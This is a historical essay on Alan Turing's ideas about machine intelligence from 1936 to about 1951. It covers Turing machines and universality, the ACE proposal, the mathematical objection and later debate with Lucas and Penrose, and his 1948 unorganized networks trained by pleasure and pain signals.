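# Alan Turing's vision of machine intelligence and its place in the early history of AI

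## The universal machine and the question Turing took up after the war

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science. In 1936 he described an imaginary machine that could carry out any calculation a person can do by following rules. Between 1945 and 1952, as engineers in Britain and the United States built the first electronic computers, he argued that a machine of this kind could think, proposed ways to make it do so, and speculated about the consequences. British researchers came to call the subject machine intelligence. The name "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, the year after he died.

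Born in London, Turing studied mathematics at King's College, Cambridge, and became a fellow there in 1935, at 22. He wrote his paper on computation at King's, then spent two years at Princeton and took a doctorate in logic. In September 1939 he joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking headquarters. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, credits him with breaking the German navy's version of the Enigma cipher and with the main part in designing the bombe, a machine that searched at high speed for Enigma settings. In October 1945 he moved to the National Physical Laboratory in London to design an electronic computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). Frustrated by delays, he left in 1948 for the University of Manchester, where a very small computer had just run its first program. In 1952 the authorities prosecuted him for a homosexual relationship, then a crime in Britain,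 and he underwent hormone injections to avoid prison. He died of cyanide poisoning at his home in Wilmslow, Cheshire, on 7 June 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Alan Turing* treats suicide as the most likely explanation, while Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, call the circumstances mysterious.

### A machine made of rules

The 1936 paper addressed a problem in logic posed by the German mathematician David Hilbert, who had asked whether some method could decide, for any mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists. Turing learned of this "decision problem" (in German, *Entscheidungsproblem*) from lectures that the mathematician Max Newman gave at Cambridge in 1935. Showing that such a method was impossible required a definition of "method", and the existing talk of "mechanical" procedures was loose. *On Computable Numbers,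 With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) started from a person calculating on paper. The person has a limited memory, so a machine with a finite number of internal conditions ought to be able to do the same work.

The machine, which logicians soon named the Turing machine, has a tape of unlimited length divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. A scanner examines one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of states. In a single step it can print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state. A table of rules specifies what it does for each combination of state and scanned symbol. The state also works as a small memory. If a machine goes into one state after scanning a 0 and another after scanning a 1, its state when it reaches the next square still records which symbol it scanned.

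Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. It starts on a blank tape in state *a*, and in the simplified lettering that Copeland uses, its whole table is this:

| State | Scanned square | Operations | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | print 0, move right | b |
| b | blank | move right | c |
| c | blank | print 1, move right | d |
| d | blank | move right | a |

When the machine is in state *a* on a blank square, the first line applies, so it prints 0, moves right and enters state *b*. The new square is also blank, so it moves right again without printing and enters *c*. There it prints 1, moves right and enters *d*. It then moves right once more and returns to state *a* on a blank square, leaving 0, blank, 1, blank behind it, and the cycle repeats. Turing kept every second square free for rough notes that the machine could later erase, though this machine is too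 simple to need any.

With this exact definition of "method", Turing proved that no such machine can solve Hilbert's problem. Critics later used results of this sort to argue against thinking machines. The American logician Alonzo Church had reached the same answer slightly earlier with a very different definition, but the two definitions cover exactly the same calculations. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that they capture every rote procedure. It is not a theorem, because "rote procedure" is an informal idea, but by 1948 Turing wrote that logicians agreed on it.

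### One machine in place of many

A machine with the table above can only print alternating digits, and a different job needs a different table. Turing then noticed that a table can be written as a row of symbols, so a tape can hold it. In his code, D followed by some number of A's names a state, and D followed by some number of C's names a symbol, so D alone is a blank, DC is 0 and DCC is 1. The first line of the table becomes DADDCRDAA, which means state *a*, blank, print 0, move right, go to state *b*. Four such strings, separated by semicolons, describe the whole machine.

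The universal machine is a Turing machine whose own fixed table lets it read these descriptions and act on them. Suppose its tape holds the description of the alternating machine and a note that this machine is in state *a* and scanning a blank. The universal machine searches the description for the rule for that pair. It finds the instruction to print 0, does so, and writes down the imitated machine's new state and position. Then it searches for the rule for state *b* and a blank, and so on. It works slowly, but it produces the same digits as the original, and with another description on the tape it would produce the output of another machine. Turing said in a 1947 lecture in London that the complexity of the imitated machine lies entirely in the tape.

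Engineers worked very differently. The bombe did one job. Colossus, the electronic codebreaking machine at Bletchley Park, and ENIAC, its American successor, were more flexible, but operators had to change cables and switches to prepare them for a new task. In a computer that keeps its instructions in memory, a new task requires only new instructions. Turing concluded in a 1948 report that one machine would suffice, and that the "office work" of programming it would replace the engineering problem of building many. Copeland and Proudfoot trace the modern computer to this idea, although historians dispute how much the 1936 paper shaped the machines that engineers built.

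His 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, shows what the office work looks like inside a machine. An instruction to add the number in position 6809 of the store to the number in position 4302, and put the result back in 4302, might be written as 6809430217, where 17 is the code for that operation. Instructions and data thus sit in the same store in the same form. Other instructions send the machine back to an earlier point until some condition holds, so a short program can govern a very long calculation. Turing compared this with a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's each morning on his way to school. She could ask him every day, or put up one notice in the hall that tells him to ask for her shoes and to destroy the notice once he has them.

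Unlike the universal machine, real computers have finite storage. A long tape would also be too slow to search in practice. Turing estimated in 1947 that with three million entries on a tape, the average search would pass over a million of them, and he compared this to looking things up in papyrus scrolls. The ACE would store information as sound pulses in tubes of mercury and could reach any item in about a thousandth of a second or less. He called such computers practical versions of the universal machine. As a working rule, he said the ACE could do any job that a human computer (then the term for a clerk who calculated for a living) could do, in one ten-thousandth of the time.

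### Discrete states and storage capacity

By 1950 Turing was describing digital computers as one kind of discrete-state machine, a machine that jumps from one definite state to another, as a light switch does between on and off. He conceded that strictly speaking no such machine exists, since everything physical moves continuously, but a switch's intermediate positions can be ignored for most purposes. His example was a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second. A lever can hold it still, and a lamp lights in one of its three positions. Two small tables describe the device completely. One gives the next position for each present position and lever setting, and the other gives the positions in which the lamp is on.

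Anyone who has the tables, the starting position and the lever settings can predict everything the wheel will do. Turing contrasted this with the universe, where shifting one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Small errors do not grow in that way in a discrete-state machine. A computer can also work out such a machine's behaviour from its table. Given enough storage and speed, a digital computer can therefore mimic any discrete-state machine, which is what "universal" means in the 1950 paper.

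How much a machine can do depends mainly on how many states it has. Because this number can be enormous, Turing used its logarithm to measure storage capacity. A machine with *N* possible states has a capacity of log₂ *N* binary digits. One on-off switch has two states and a capacity of 1, while ten switches have 1,024 states and a capacity of 10. The wheel, with three states, has a capacity of about 1.6. When two machines work together, their numbers of states multiply, so their capacities add.

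The 1948 report, which Copeland reprints, gives rough capacities for existing machines. A Brunsviga, a popular desk calculator, had 90 binary digits. ENIAC had about 600, leaving out its punched cards and keeping its program fixed, and the Manchester machine had 1,100 as it stood on 8 July 1948. Turing gave 60,000 for the ACE as planned. In a lecture the previous year he had said about 200,000, perhaps as much as the memory of a minnow. Sixty thousand binary digits is 7.5 kilobytes, less than a short text document with its formatting, but it was a hundred times ENIAC's capacity. Because capacity is the logarithm of the number of possible states, the ACE would have had ENIAC's number of states raised to the hundredth power.

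By 1950 the Manchester computer could store about 165,000 binary digits. Turing illustrated this scale with a clerk who has a hundred sheets of paper, each with room for 1,500 decimal digits. The clerk could fill them in 10^150,000 ways, roughly the number of states of three Manchester machines combined. Turing cared more about storage than about fast arithmetic. He told an audience in 1947 that speed would make a computer commercially worthwhile, but that without a large store it could do only rather trivial things, and that any sort of "genuine intelligence" would take much larger stores than anyone could yet provide.

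### General-purpose is not the same as intelligent

A general-purpose computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write down as rules, given enough storage and time. For Turing's abstract machines, this is a mathematical result. The claim that a computer could have general intelligence goes further, because it requires that at least one possible program would let the machine handle the range of intellectual tasks that people can. The 1936 paper does not prove that such a program exists or explain how to find one.

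A computer's universality is different from the versatility of today's AI systems, but people still confuse the two. IBM Alumni Australia's *Ninety Years of Computable Numbers* (2026), an anniversary essay, traces that versatility "straight back to the universal machine". Universality explains why the same hardware can run a language model and a payroll program, but not why the language model can handle both law and chemistry. The computers of the early 1950s were also general-purpose, within the limits of their memory, yet they could do nothing of the kind. The difference lies in the programs, the training behind them, and the vastly larger machines needed to run them.

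In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one about the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by asking typed questions. If any discrete-state machine could do well in the game, a digital computer could do equally well by mimicking it, so Turing could ask about one particular computer instead of every possible discrete-state machine. The question became whether that computer could do well with more storage, more speed and a suitable program. Universality did not settle the answer, and Turing argued for his own on other grounds. Extending the argument from universality to brains also requires a premise about what brains are like, which he took up in a 1951 broadcast.

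In a letter to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, probably from 1946, Turing wrote that in working on the ACE he was more interested in "producing models of the action of the brain" than in practical computing. He expected that people would at first use the machine only to follow instructions, without criticism or originality. But its construction also allowed it to try out variations in its behaviour and keep or reject them, which would require changing only the data in its memory, not its wiring. The general-purpose machine was by then a funded engineering project, and Turing wanted to know what one would have to put into it, or let it find out for itself, before it showed intelligence.

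### What he wrote, and when others could read it

Turing had started thinking about machine intelligence during the war. Donald Michie, a fellow codebreaker who later founded a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh, told Copeland in the 1990s that Turing had circulated a typewritten paper on the subject among his colleagues at Bletchley Park. No copy survives. Copeland calls it undoubtedly the earliest paper in the field and thinks it probably dealt with mechanical problem-solving and learning from experience, but the only evidence for it is Michie's memory some fifty years later.

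The surviving texts are easier to date, though many were not published until decades later. Hodges gives their publication history in *Alan Turing's Scientific Papers*.

| Text | Written or delivered | First published |
|---|---|---|
| *Proposed Electronic Calculator* (the ACE report) | late 1945 or early 1946 | 1972 |
| Lecture to the London Mathematical Society | 20 February 1947 | 1986 |
| *Intelligent Machinery* (report for the National Physical Laboratory) | summer 1948 | 1968 |
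| *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* | by 1950 | 1950, in the journal *Mind* |
| *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (talk in Manchester) | about 1951 | 1959, in his mother's memoir of him |
| *Can Digital Computers Think?* (radio talk) | 1951 | 1999 |
| *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?* (radio discussion with three others) | 1952 | 1999 |
| *Chess* (part of a chapter in *Faster than Thought*) | by 1953 | 1953 |

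The date of the 1948 report has caused confusion. A 1969 edition placed it in September 1947 and altered a date in the text, so that Turing seemed to describe the Manchester computer as working in August 1947. As Copeland points out, that computer first ran on 21 June 1948, and both Turing's draft and the finished report have the later date.

When Turing died, his only writings on machine intelligence in print were the chess essay and the article in *Mind*, a philosophy journal. British listeners might have heard him on the radio, and colleagues had read his reports or talked with him. Anyone else who came to the subject in the 1950s had to judge his views largely from the *Mind* article.

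## The ACE proposal and the 1947 London lecture: a machine allowed to make mistakes

Turing's earliest surviving remarks on machine intelligence are a few sentences in an engineering document, *Proposed Electronic Calculator*. John Womersley, head of the mathematics division at the National Physical Laboratory, had read *On Computable Numbers* before the war and went to the United States early in 1945 to learn about ENIAC and its planned successor, EDVAC. According to Carpenter and Doran (2014), he then hired Turing as a one-man section and showed him the EDVAC report. By their account, Turing finished the proposal by the end of 1945, and Womersley and the physicist Douglas Hartree supported it before the laboratory's executive committee the following March. Its 48 pages include circuit designs, sample programs and a cost estimate.

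Copeland and Proudfoot describe how the laboratory's managers expected a national computer to serve "the whole country", while Turing, their new recruit, spoke of building "a brain". The evidence for that phrase is a 1997 interview with Don Bayley, a wartime colleague, but the proposal's remarks on chess also suggest that Turing was thinking about machine intelligence. He wrote that the ACE could easily play "a rather bad game". The game would be bad because chess requires intelligence and he had so far treated the machine as having none. He added that there were "indications", which he did not explain, that a machine could display intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes". Following this up, he thought, could probably produce very good chess.

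Turing also did not explain why intelligence should bring mistakes with it. Copeland thinks he probably had in mind search guided by rules of thumb, which he knew well from the bombe. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to its end, so it has to cut the search short, and a rule that usually picks good moves will sometimes reject the best one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead connects the remark with Turing's 1947 lecture, which discussed mistakes in relation to the limits of formal proof. Copeland's reading suits chess better, because chess is finite and no theorem of logic prevents a machine from playing it perfectly if it has enough time. In both the remark and the lecture, Turing was willing to give up guaranteed correctness for a method that could achieve more.

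Turing (1946) went further in his November letter to the psychiatrist Ashby about modelling the brain. He compared the ACE's first, strictly disciplined use to the work of the lower centres of the nervous system, which handle reflexes. Even if a brain learns by growing new connections between its nerve cells, he wrote, the ACE could model that growth, and at worst it would run slightly slower than a machine built for the purpose. He therefore advised Ashby to do his experiments on the ACE instead of building special equipment.

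Ashby built his machine, the homeostat, anyway. It changed its own connections until it reached a stable state. He would have waited a long time for the ACE, since even the pilot version did not run a program until May 1950. According to a summary in Archives Hub, a catalogue of British archive collections, he later wrote to Turing that he thought the ACE could imitate the homeostat.

### The pupil and the master

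On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured on the ACE to the London Mathematical Society. Copeland, who reprints the text, knows of no earlier public lecture that mentioned computer intelligence. Most of Turing's lecture concerned storage and programming. Towards the end he divided the people who would work with the machine into "masters", who would write its programs, and "servants", who would feed it punched cards and repair it. He expected mechanical limbs and sense organs to replace the servants eventually. The masters could be replaced too, because once a technique became routine someone could write a program for it. He thought the masters might protect their jobs by surrounding the work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". This led him to ask how far a computer could, in principle, simulate human activities.

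Turing started from the familiar remark that computers can do only what people instruct them to do. He agreed in one sense, since a computer that did anything else would be malfunctioning. He also accepted that people had so far given computers only jobs they had thought out in detail. But a computer stores its instructions as numbers, so a program can do arithmetic on them.

Earlier in the lecture he had given the example of a program that repeatedly improves an estimate *u* of 1/*a*. The program also calculates a quantity that is 0 while the estimate is poor and becomes 1 once the difference between 1 and *au* falls below 2⁻³¹. It adds this quantity to one of its own instructions. Adding 0 leaves the instruction unchanged, so the calculation repeats until the quantity becomes 1, which changes the instruction and moves the machine on to the next part of the job.

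In the 1947 lecture, Turing asked his audience to imagine instructions that kept modifying themselves until they had "altered out of all recognition". The machine might still produce the results its users first wanted, but by a much more efficient method that nobody had expected. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and had added much more by his own work. In that case, he said, "I feel that one is obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence".

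The comparison illustrates how the author of a self-altering program may have no idea what it will do, even though its starting instructions and inputs determine everything it does. Turing thought useful progress that the author had not foreseen was enough to count as intelligence. This will not satisfy someone who thinks intelligence also requires understanding or feeling, and critics pressed him on that point two years later.

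Turing estimated the brain's memory at about ten thousand million binary digits, but supposed that vision and other "comparatively wasteful" uses took up most of it. He thought a few million digits might be enough for real progress in a narrow field such as chess, though this was still more than ten times the capacity he gave for the ACE. Beating an average player did not impress him. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had told him of winning games by following rules of thumb, and a program could probably do the same. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," Turing said. Self-altering instructions made this possible, but he admitted that they did "not get us very far". A machine would also need some way to tell good alterations from bad ones. Turing offered none in the lecture, and his proposals for teaching machines came later.

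### A question the machine cannot answer

Turing then took up an argument from his own branch of mathematics, which he later called the mathematical objection. It combines a theorem about machines with a claim about people.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) explains the theorem with an imagined computer that has unlimited storage and answers questions with "Yes" or "No". An interrogator describes a second machine to it and asks, "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" Turing wrote that if the second machine has a certain fairly simple relation to the first, the first will either answer wrongly or never answer. He left out the proof, which is short.

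We can use the computer under interrogation, M, to design another machine, D. Whatever anyone asks D, it works out how M would reply to one fixed question, "Will D ever answer 'Yes' to any question?", and gives the opposite answer. If M would go on calculating forever, so does D. D needs a description of itself for this, which a program can get without circularity by storing a description of most of itself and calculating the rest from that.

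Now the interrogator asks M whether D will ever answer "Yes". There are three possibilities.

| M's reply | What D does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | answers "No" to every question | M is wrong |
| "No" | answers "Yes" to every question | M is wrong |
| none | never answers any question | the right answer is "No", but M does not give it |

An engineer could build an improved machine that works like M but has the right answer about D built in. The same recipe would then produce a new D from the improved machine, and the improved machine would fail on the question about the new D. Every machine therefore has questions it cannot answer correctly, though another machine may answer them easily. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel had found a related limit in 1931. Any consistent system of logic strong enough for arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.

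According to the second half of the objection, people do not share this limit. As Turing put it in 1947, a mathematician who met such a problem would look for new methods of proof and "ought eventually to be able to reach a decision". If people can settle every such question and no machine can, then a human mind is not a machine. Copeland (2008) points out in *The Mathematical Objection* that the American logician Emil Post had arrived at a version of this argument by 1921. Post later wrote that once someone has built the machine, "we could prove a theorem it does not prove".

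### Fair play for machines

Turing first replied, in the London lecture, by asking for "fair play" for the machine. A machine that must never be wrong has to leave some questions unanswered, but its designers could let it give occasional wrong answers instead. Human mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and their colleagues overlook the mistakes and give them another chance. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he said. Several theorems came close to proving this, but they did not address how much intelligence a machine might show if it were allowed to make mistakes.

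The theorem still applies to a machine that makes mistakes. If M answers the question about D, its answer will be wrong. But people give wrong answers too, so this failure no longer distinguishes the machine from them.

A machine can follow its rules perfectly and still make mistakes. In 1950 Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", which come from a mechanical or electrical fault, from "errors of conclusion". A computer in perfect working order could type "0 = 1" repeatedly. In a less contrived case, it could generalise from past observations by a method that usually works but sometimes gives a false result.

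In his talk of about 1951 he went further and argued that originality carries a risk of mistakes. He observed that the most reliable people do not usually find really new methods. He was appealing to common experience and had no study to support the claim. He also saw that tolerance for error needed limits. A machine that produced all possible statements would eventually produce every true one, but about half of its output would be false, so its verdicts would be worthless. He wanted a machine whose statements were true much more often than that, though he doubted that anyone could state this requirement exactly.

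Turing also applied his idea of fair play to education. A mathematician trains for years, which he compared to putting instruction tables into a machine, so he thought it unfair to expect a machine to build up many such tables alone. Few people add much to human knowledge, he said, and he saw no reason to expect more of a machine. It would need contact with people to adapt to their standards. He suggested chess partly because the opponent's moves would provide this contact automatically.

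In 1950 Turing addressed the claim that people are free of such limits. His "short answer" was that nobody had proved it, but he thought the objection deserved more. Someone who asks a machine the critical question knows that its answer is wrong, and feels superior. Turing accepted that the feeling was genuine but gave it little weight, because people are so often wrong themselves. The person has also beaten only one machine. "There would be no question of triumphing simultaneously over *all* machines," he wrote. Another machine may be cleverer than the person who beat the first.

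This last reply exposes a gap in the objection. Even if, for every machine, some person can answer a question that it cannot, it does not follow that a single person can do this for every machine. A person would have to do so to show that they were not a machine themselves.

Copeland observes that Turing nonetheless had some sympathy with the claim about people. In the 1951 talk, Turing said there must be cases where the machine fails to give an answer "but a mathematician would ...". This sympathy may be why the short answer did not satisfy him, and why in both 1947 and 1951 he went on from the objection to discuss learning.

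### The later dispute

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas made the objection famous in 1961. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, said that he wrote his original paper following Turing's 1950 article, to show that minds are not Turing machines. He chose Gödel's theorem because it gave him "something more", although Turing's theorem is far easier to prove and applies directly to machines.

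Gödel had shown how to construct, for any suitable system of logic, a sentence equivalent to the claim that the system cannot prove that sentence. If the system is consistent, the sentence is true but the system cannot prove it. A person who follows this reasoning therefore seems to see a truth that a machine confined to the system cannot prove. Lucas concluded that no scientific enquiry could ever exhaust the human mind.

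To know that the Gödel sentence is true, a person must know that the system is consistent, and for a system as complicated as a mathematician's mind this may be impossible. In a 1972 note that Copeland quotes, Gödel allowed that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, although no one could prove that it was equivalent, or even that all its theorems were correct. He thought his results would show that the mind is not mechanical only if the human mind can in principle settle every question about numbers. Nobody has proved that it can, so Turing's short answer still holds against anyone who relies on the theorem alone.

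The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by any procedure they could know to be sound, and that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can reproduce. Penrose also rejected Turing's appeal to human error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did so because he was a mathematical Platonist, who believed that mathematical truths exist independently of people. The logician Martin Davis has defended Turing against Penrose.

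Their disagreement is partly about whether the argument describes actual or idealised mathematicians. Turing's reply applies directly to actual mathematicians, because they make mistakes. It would not apply to an idealised mathematician who never made any, but then the argument would need some reason to believe that human minds can be infallible in this way, and the theorem does not provide one.

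Another problem for Penrose involves one of Turing's own inventions. In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Turing imagined a machine connected to an "oracle", a device that supplies answers no Turing machine can calculate, and showed that oracle machines also have questions they cannot answer. Penrose conceded in *Shadows of the Mind* that his argument worked against oracle machines "almost without change", however powerful the oracle, and called this conclusion "rather alarming". Adding an uncomputable process to the brain would therefore not be enough if that process worked like an oracle. He suggested that the mind might not be equivalent to any oracle machine, and yet be unable to solve some of the problems that defeat ordinary computers. Copeland objects that this gives up the confidence in human powers on which the argument depends. The problem is serious for Penrose, who wanted a scientific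 theory of the mind, but much less so for Lucas, who did not expect one.

Piccinini (2003), in *Alan Turing and the Mathematical Objection*, interprets Turing as believing that there was no upper bound to the truths people could prove, because they could always invent new rules and methods. A machine would then have to be able to do the same. Copeland, who says that Piccinini also stresses this point, finds Turing's answer in the self-altering instructions of 1947. A machine with new instructions is in effect a different Turing machine, and it fails on different questions. Copeland proposes that each stage of a developing mind is equivalent to some Turing machine, and that learning moves the mind from one machine to the next. He finds the beginnings of this idea in letters that Turing wrote to Max Newman in about 1940. Turing told Newman that different machines allow different sets of proofs,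 and that choosing a suitable machine brings what one can prove closer to what is true.

In those letters, choosing a machine still required "intuition". After the war, Turing dropped the word and wrote about learning instead. His biographer Andrew Hodges believes that Turing had changed his mind, and guesses that this happened around 1941. In Hodges's view, Turing had decided that computable processes could account for everything the brain does. Copeland finds no evidence for this in the texts, and quotes Peter Hilton, who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, as saying that if Turing's thinking did change so dramatically, he "concealed the fact very effectively".

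Learning does not remove the limit altogether. Gödel remarked that if a fixed mechanical plan determines how each machine is replaced by the next, a single machine can represent the whole series, and there will be a question that this machine cannot answer. Turing granted the point in 1950, when he wrote that the rules that completely describe a learning machine never change and that learning alters only rules of a lesser kind. Copeland suggests that Turing might have appealed to the random element he wanted in learning machines. Randomness could make the series of machines uncomputable, but it would not make the new methods correct.

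When a machine is taught from outside, its later behaviour depends on information that its first program did not contain. The theorem does not cover what a machine can achieve when a teacher keeps supplying it with better methods. Mathematicians also learn much of what they know from other people, and in 1947 Turing asked for machines to have the same opportunity.

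## The 1948 report: training random networks by reward and punishment

In mid-1947 Turing applied for a year's leave from the National Physical Laboratory, which he spent in Cambridge. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, wrote in a letter that July that Turing had so far planned the ACE for work like that of "the lower parts of the brain". Turing now wanted to see how much a machine could do for the higher parts, for example whether it could learn by experience. Darwin thought this was theoretical work and "better done away from here". He was willing to pay Turing's full salary, but Turing preferred half so that he would feel free to play tennis in the mornings.

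Turing wrote up his results for the laboratory in July and August 1948. *Intelligent machinery* (Turing, 1948) began with five reasons why people assumed that machines could not be intelligent. They disliked the thought of having intellectual rivals, or felt that the attempt was irreverent. They knew only the crude machinery from before 1940. Some relied on Gödel's theorem and related results, and others held that any intelligence in a machine merely reflected its maker's.

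Turing answered the argument from Gödel as he had in London, by allowing the machine to make mistakes, but with a new illustration. In a well-known story, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, as a small boy, saw a short cut for a sum such as 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54 and at once wrote down the answer, 483. Turing imagined giving the class a similar sum in which the ninth number was 112, where the pattern called for 111. Gauss might miss the change and get the sum wrong by using the same kind of short cut that had made him quick, while duller children who added the numbers one by one would get it right.

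Most of the report is about learning. Turing called anything that changes a machine's behaviour from outside "interference". "Screwdriver interference" replaces the machine's parts, while "paper interference" only gives it information. In a universal machine, paper interference can achieve as much as screwdriver interference. People also undergo interference throughout their lives, much of it from teachers. As in his London lecture, Turing thought it unfair to expect as much of an untaught machine as of a person who had been taught. He proposed starting with a machine that could do very little and educating it.

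### Networks of identical units

For this he needed machines without a fixed purpose. He called a machine "unorganized" if it was put together largely at random from standard parts. He admitted the term was loose, and that one person might call a machine organized when another would not.

The simplest kind, the A-type, is a network of identical units. Each unit is in state 0 or state 1 and takes its two inputs from units chosen at random, which may include itself. A central clock sends out pulses, and at each pulse, or "moment", all the units update at the same time. Each unit multiplies the previous states of its two input units and subtracts the result from 1, so its new state is 0 if both inputs were 1, and 1 otherwise.

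Turing gave an example with five units. This table lists each unit's inputs and its state at six successive moments.

| Unit | Inputs from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

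At the first moment, both inputs of unit 5 (units 2 and 5) are in state 1, so unit 5 goes to 0. Every other unit has at least one input in state 0, so it goes to 1. The same rule gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 at the third moment; 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 at the fourth; and 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 at the fifth. At the sixth, the network returns to the state it was in at the fourth. Each state of the network completely determines the next, so it will alternate between the fourth and fifth states for ever.

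Every A-type network eventually enters a repeating cycle, because *N* units have only 2^*N* possible combinations of states (32 for five units). A large network can still behave in very complicated ways before it repeats. Turing was interested in such networks as "about the simplest model of a nervous system" with randomly arranged neurons, though he said little else to support the comparison.

Logicians call the units' operation NAND, short for "not and". Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) point out in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* that circuits made only of NAND units can perform any logical operation if the signals arrive at the right moments. A suitably wired A-type can therefore calculate a great deal. But a random one is unlikely to do anything useful, and nobody can train it because its wiring never changes.

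The B-type is an A-type with a switch in every connection. Turing built each switch from three more units of the same kind. One sits in the line and combines the incoming signal with a signal from the other two. Those two take their inputs only from each other, so each always moves to the opposite of the other's previous state. If one is at 0 and the other at 1, they stay that way and store one binary digit. When the pair sends a 1 to the unit in the line, that unit reverses the incoming signal, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. When the pair sends a 0, the unit outputs 1 regardless, and the connection carries no information. Turing noted that if both members of the pair start in the same state, they flip together at every moment, and the connection alternates between reversing and blocking.

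Organizing a B-type means finding switch settings that make it do a particular job. Turing drew a random example with seven connections. With four blocked and three reversing, the machine passed on any signal four moments after receiving it. He also showed how two extra inputs on each connection would let someone outside the machine change its switch. He claimed that, with enough units, suitable settings would make a B-type do "any required job" and could even turn it into a universal machine with limited storage. He left out the proof because it was too far from his main argument.

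### Pencil, ink, pleasure and pain

Two training inputs for every connection would be far too many for a teacher to manage. Turing wanted to organize a whole machine through only one or two inputs, which he modeled on the rewards and punishments that he thought raising children largely depended on. He tried this approach on what he called a P-type machine.

The P-type is a Turing machine without a tape, rather than a network, and much of its table of rules is missing. In each state it performs a fixed action, and then a digit, 0 or 1, determines the next state. Turing let some of these digits depend on signals from outside or on small memory units. The teacher can influence the rest, each of which has a table entry that is uncertain (U), tentative (T0 or T1) or definite (D0 or D1). When the machine reaches an uncertain entry, it picks a digit at random, acts on it and records it as tentative.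 A pleasure signal makes all the tentative entries definite, and a pain signal makes them all uncertain again. Turing worked the machine by hand, and suggested writing tentative entries in pencil and definite ones in ink.

Copeland and Proudfoot simplify his example to a machine with five states and two actions, A and B.

| State | Entry | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | A |
| 2 | D0 | B |
| 3 | T1 | B |
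| 4 | U | A |
| 5 | D1 | B |

The machine finds its next state by doubling the number of its present state, adding 1 if the digit is 1, and taking the remainder after dividing by five. Suppose it starts in state 2. It performs B, and the definite 0 sends it to state 4. There it performs A and meets an uncertain entry. If the random choice is 0, it writes T0, a tentative 0, and goes to state 3, because 8 divided by 5 leaves 3. In state 3 it performs B, and the tentative 1 takes it back to state 2.

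Left alone, the machine will now cycle through these three states forever, performing B, A, B each time. The teacher can keep this pattern with a pleasure signal, which makes the entries for states 3 and 4 definite, or give a pain signal if they want a different one. Pain makes both entries uncertain, so the machine chooses afresh when it next reaches those states. If it picks 1 in state 4, it will stay there and repeat A until further pain signals lead it to choose differently.

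The teacher has to be careful with rewards, because pleasure makes every tentative entry permanent, including any that had nothing to do with the good behaviour. Pain cannot cancel those entries afterwards.

Turing wanted to know whether this kind of training could produce a universal machine. He thought it probably could, but with difficulty, because the P-type's memory units were scattered through the machine without any useful order. He therefore added an orderly external memory that the machine could read and change. He reported that he then succeeded in training it into a universal machine, still working on paper.

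Turing began by applying pain continuously, so that no choice could become fixed, while varying the outside signals. After watching the machine's actions for some thousands of moments, he could tell which state it was in at any time. He then eased the punishment and found out which states depended on the outside signals and which on memory. He now had the whole table and could work out which digits would turn it into the table of a universal machine. He then taught the machine by letting it wander from state to state, punishing wrong choices and rewarding right ones, until its table matched his plan. The finished machine had only one kind of instruction, which took digits *p* and *q* from two places in memory, wrote 1 − *pq* in a third, and gave the position of the next instruction. Each unit of an A-type machine also computes 1 − *pq*.

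Turing called the technique "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was not enough like teaching a child. He had designed the final table before the first lesson and used pleasure and pain only to copy it into the machine. A schoolteacher doesn't know what state a pupil's brain is in, or what state it should be in after the lesson. Copeland and Proudfoot regard the experiments as a failure if their purpose was to find general methods of teaching, since so much of the intelligence had to come from the trainer. The experiments did show that two crude signals were enough to put a very complicated set of rules into a machine that had started without them, as long as someone already knew the rules.

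Turing had begun trying methods closer to real education, but found the work too laborious by hand and hoped to continue once electronic computers were running. A computer could simulate both the unorganized machine and a fixed "teaching policy", and after leaving them to run for some time he would "break in as a kind of 'inspector of schools'" to see what progress they had made. He wanted to find out, for example, whether a machine that had learned to add would use the same routine when it learned to multiply. By the time he had a computer to use, at Manchester, his main interest had moved to biological growth, and he seems never to have simulated his networks. He proposed teaching machines again in 1950, in a different form.

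### The untrained brain

Turing also proposed that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is an unorganized machine in a newborn child. He accepted that some parts of the brain are circuits for specific functions, such as breathing and sneezing, but he thought the more intellectual activities were too varied to work this way. He argued that French and English people speak differently because the same parts of their brains have had different training, not because they have different language circuits.

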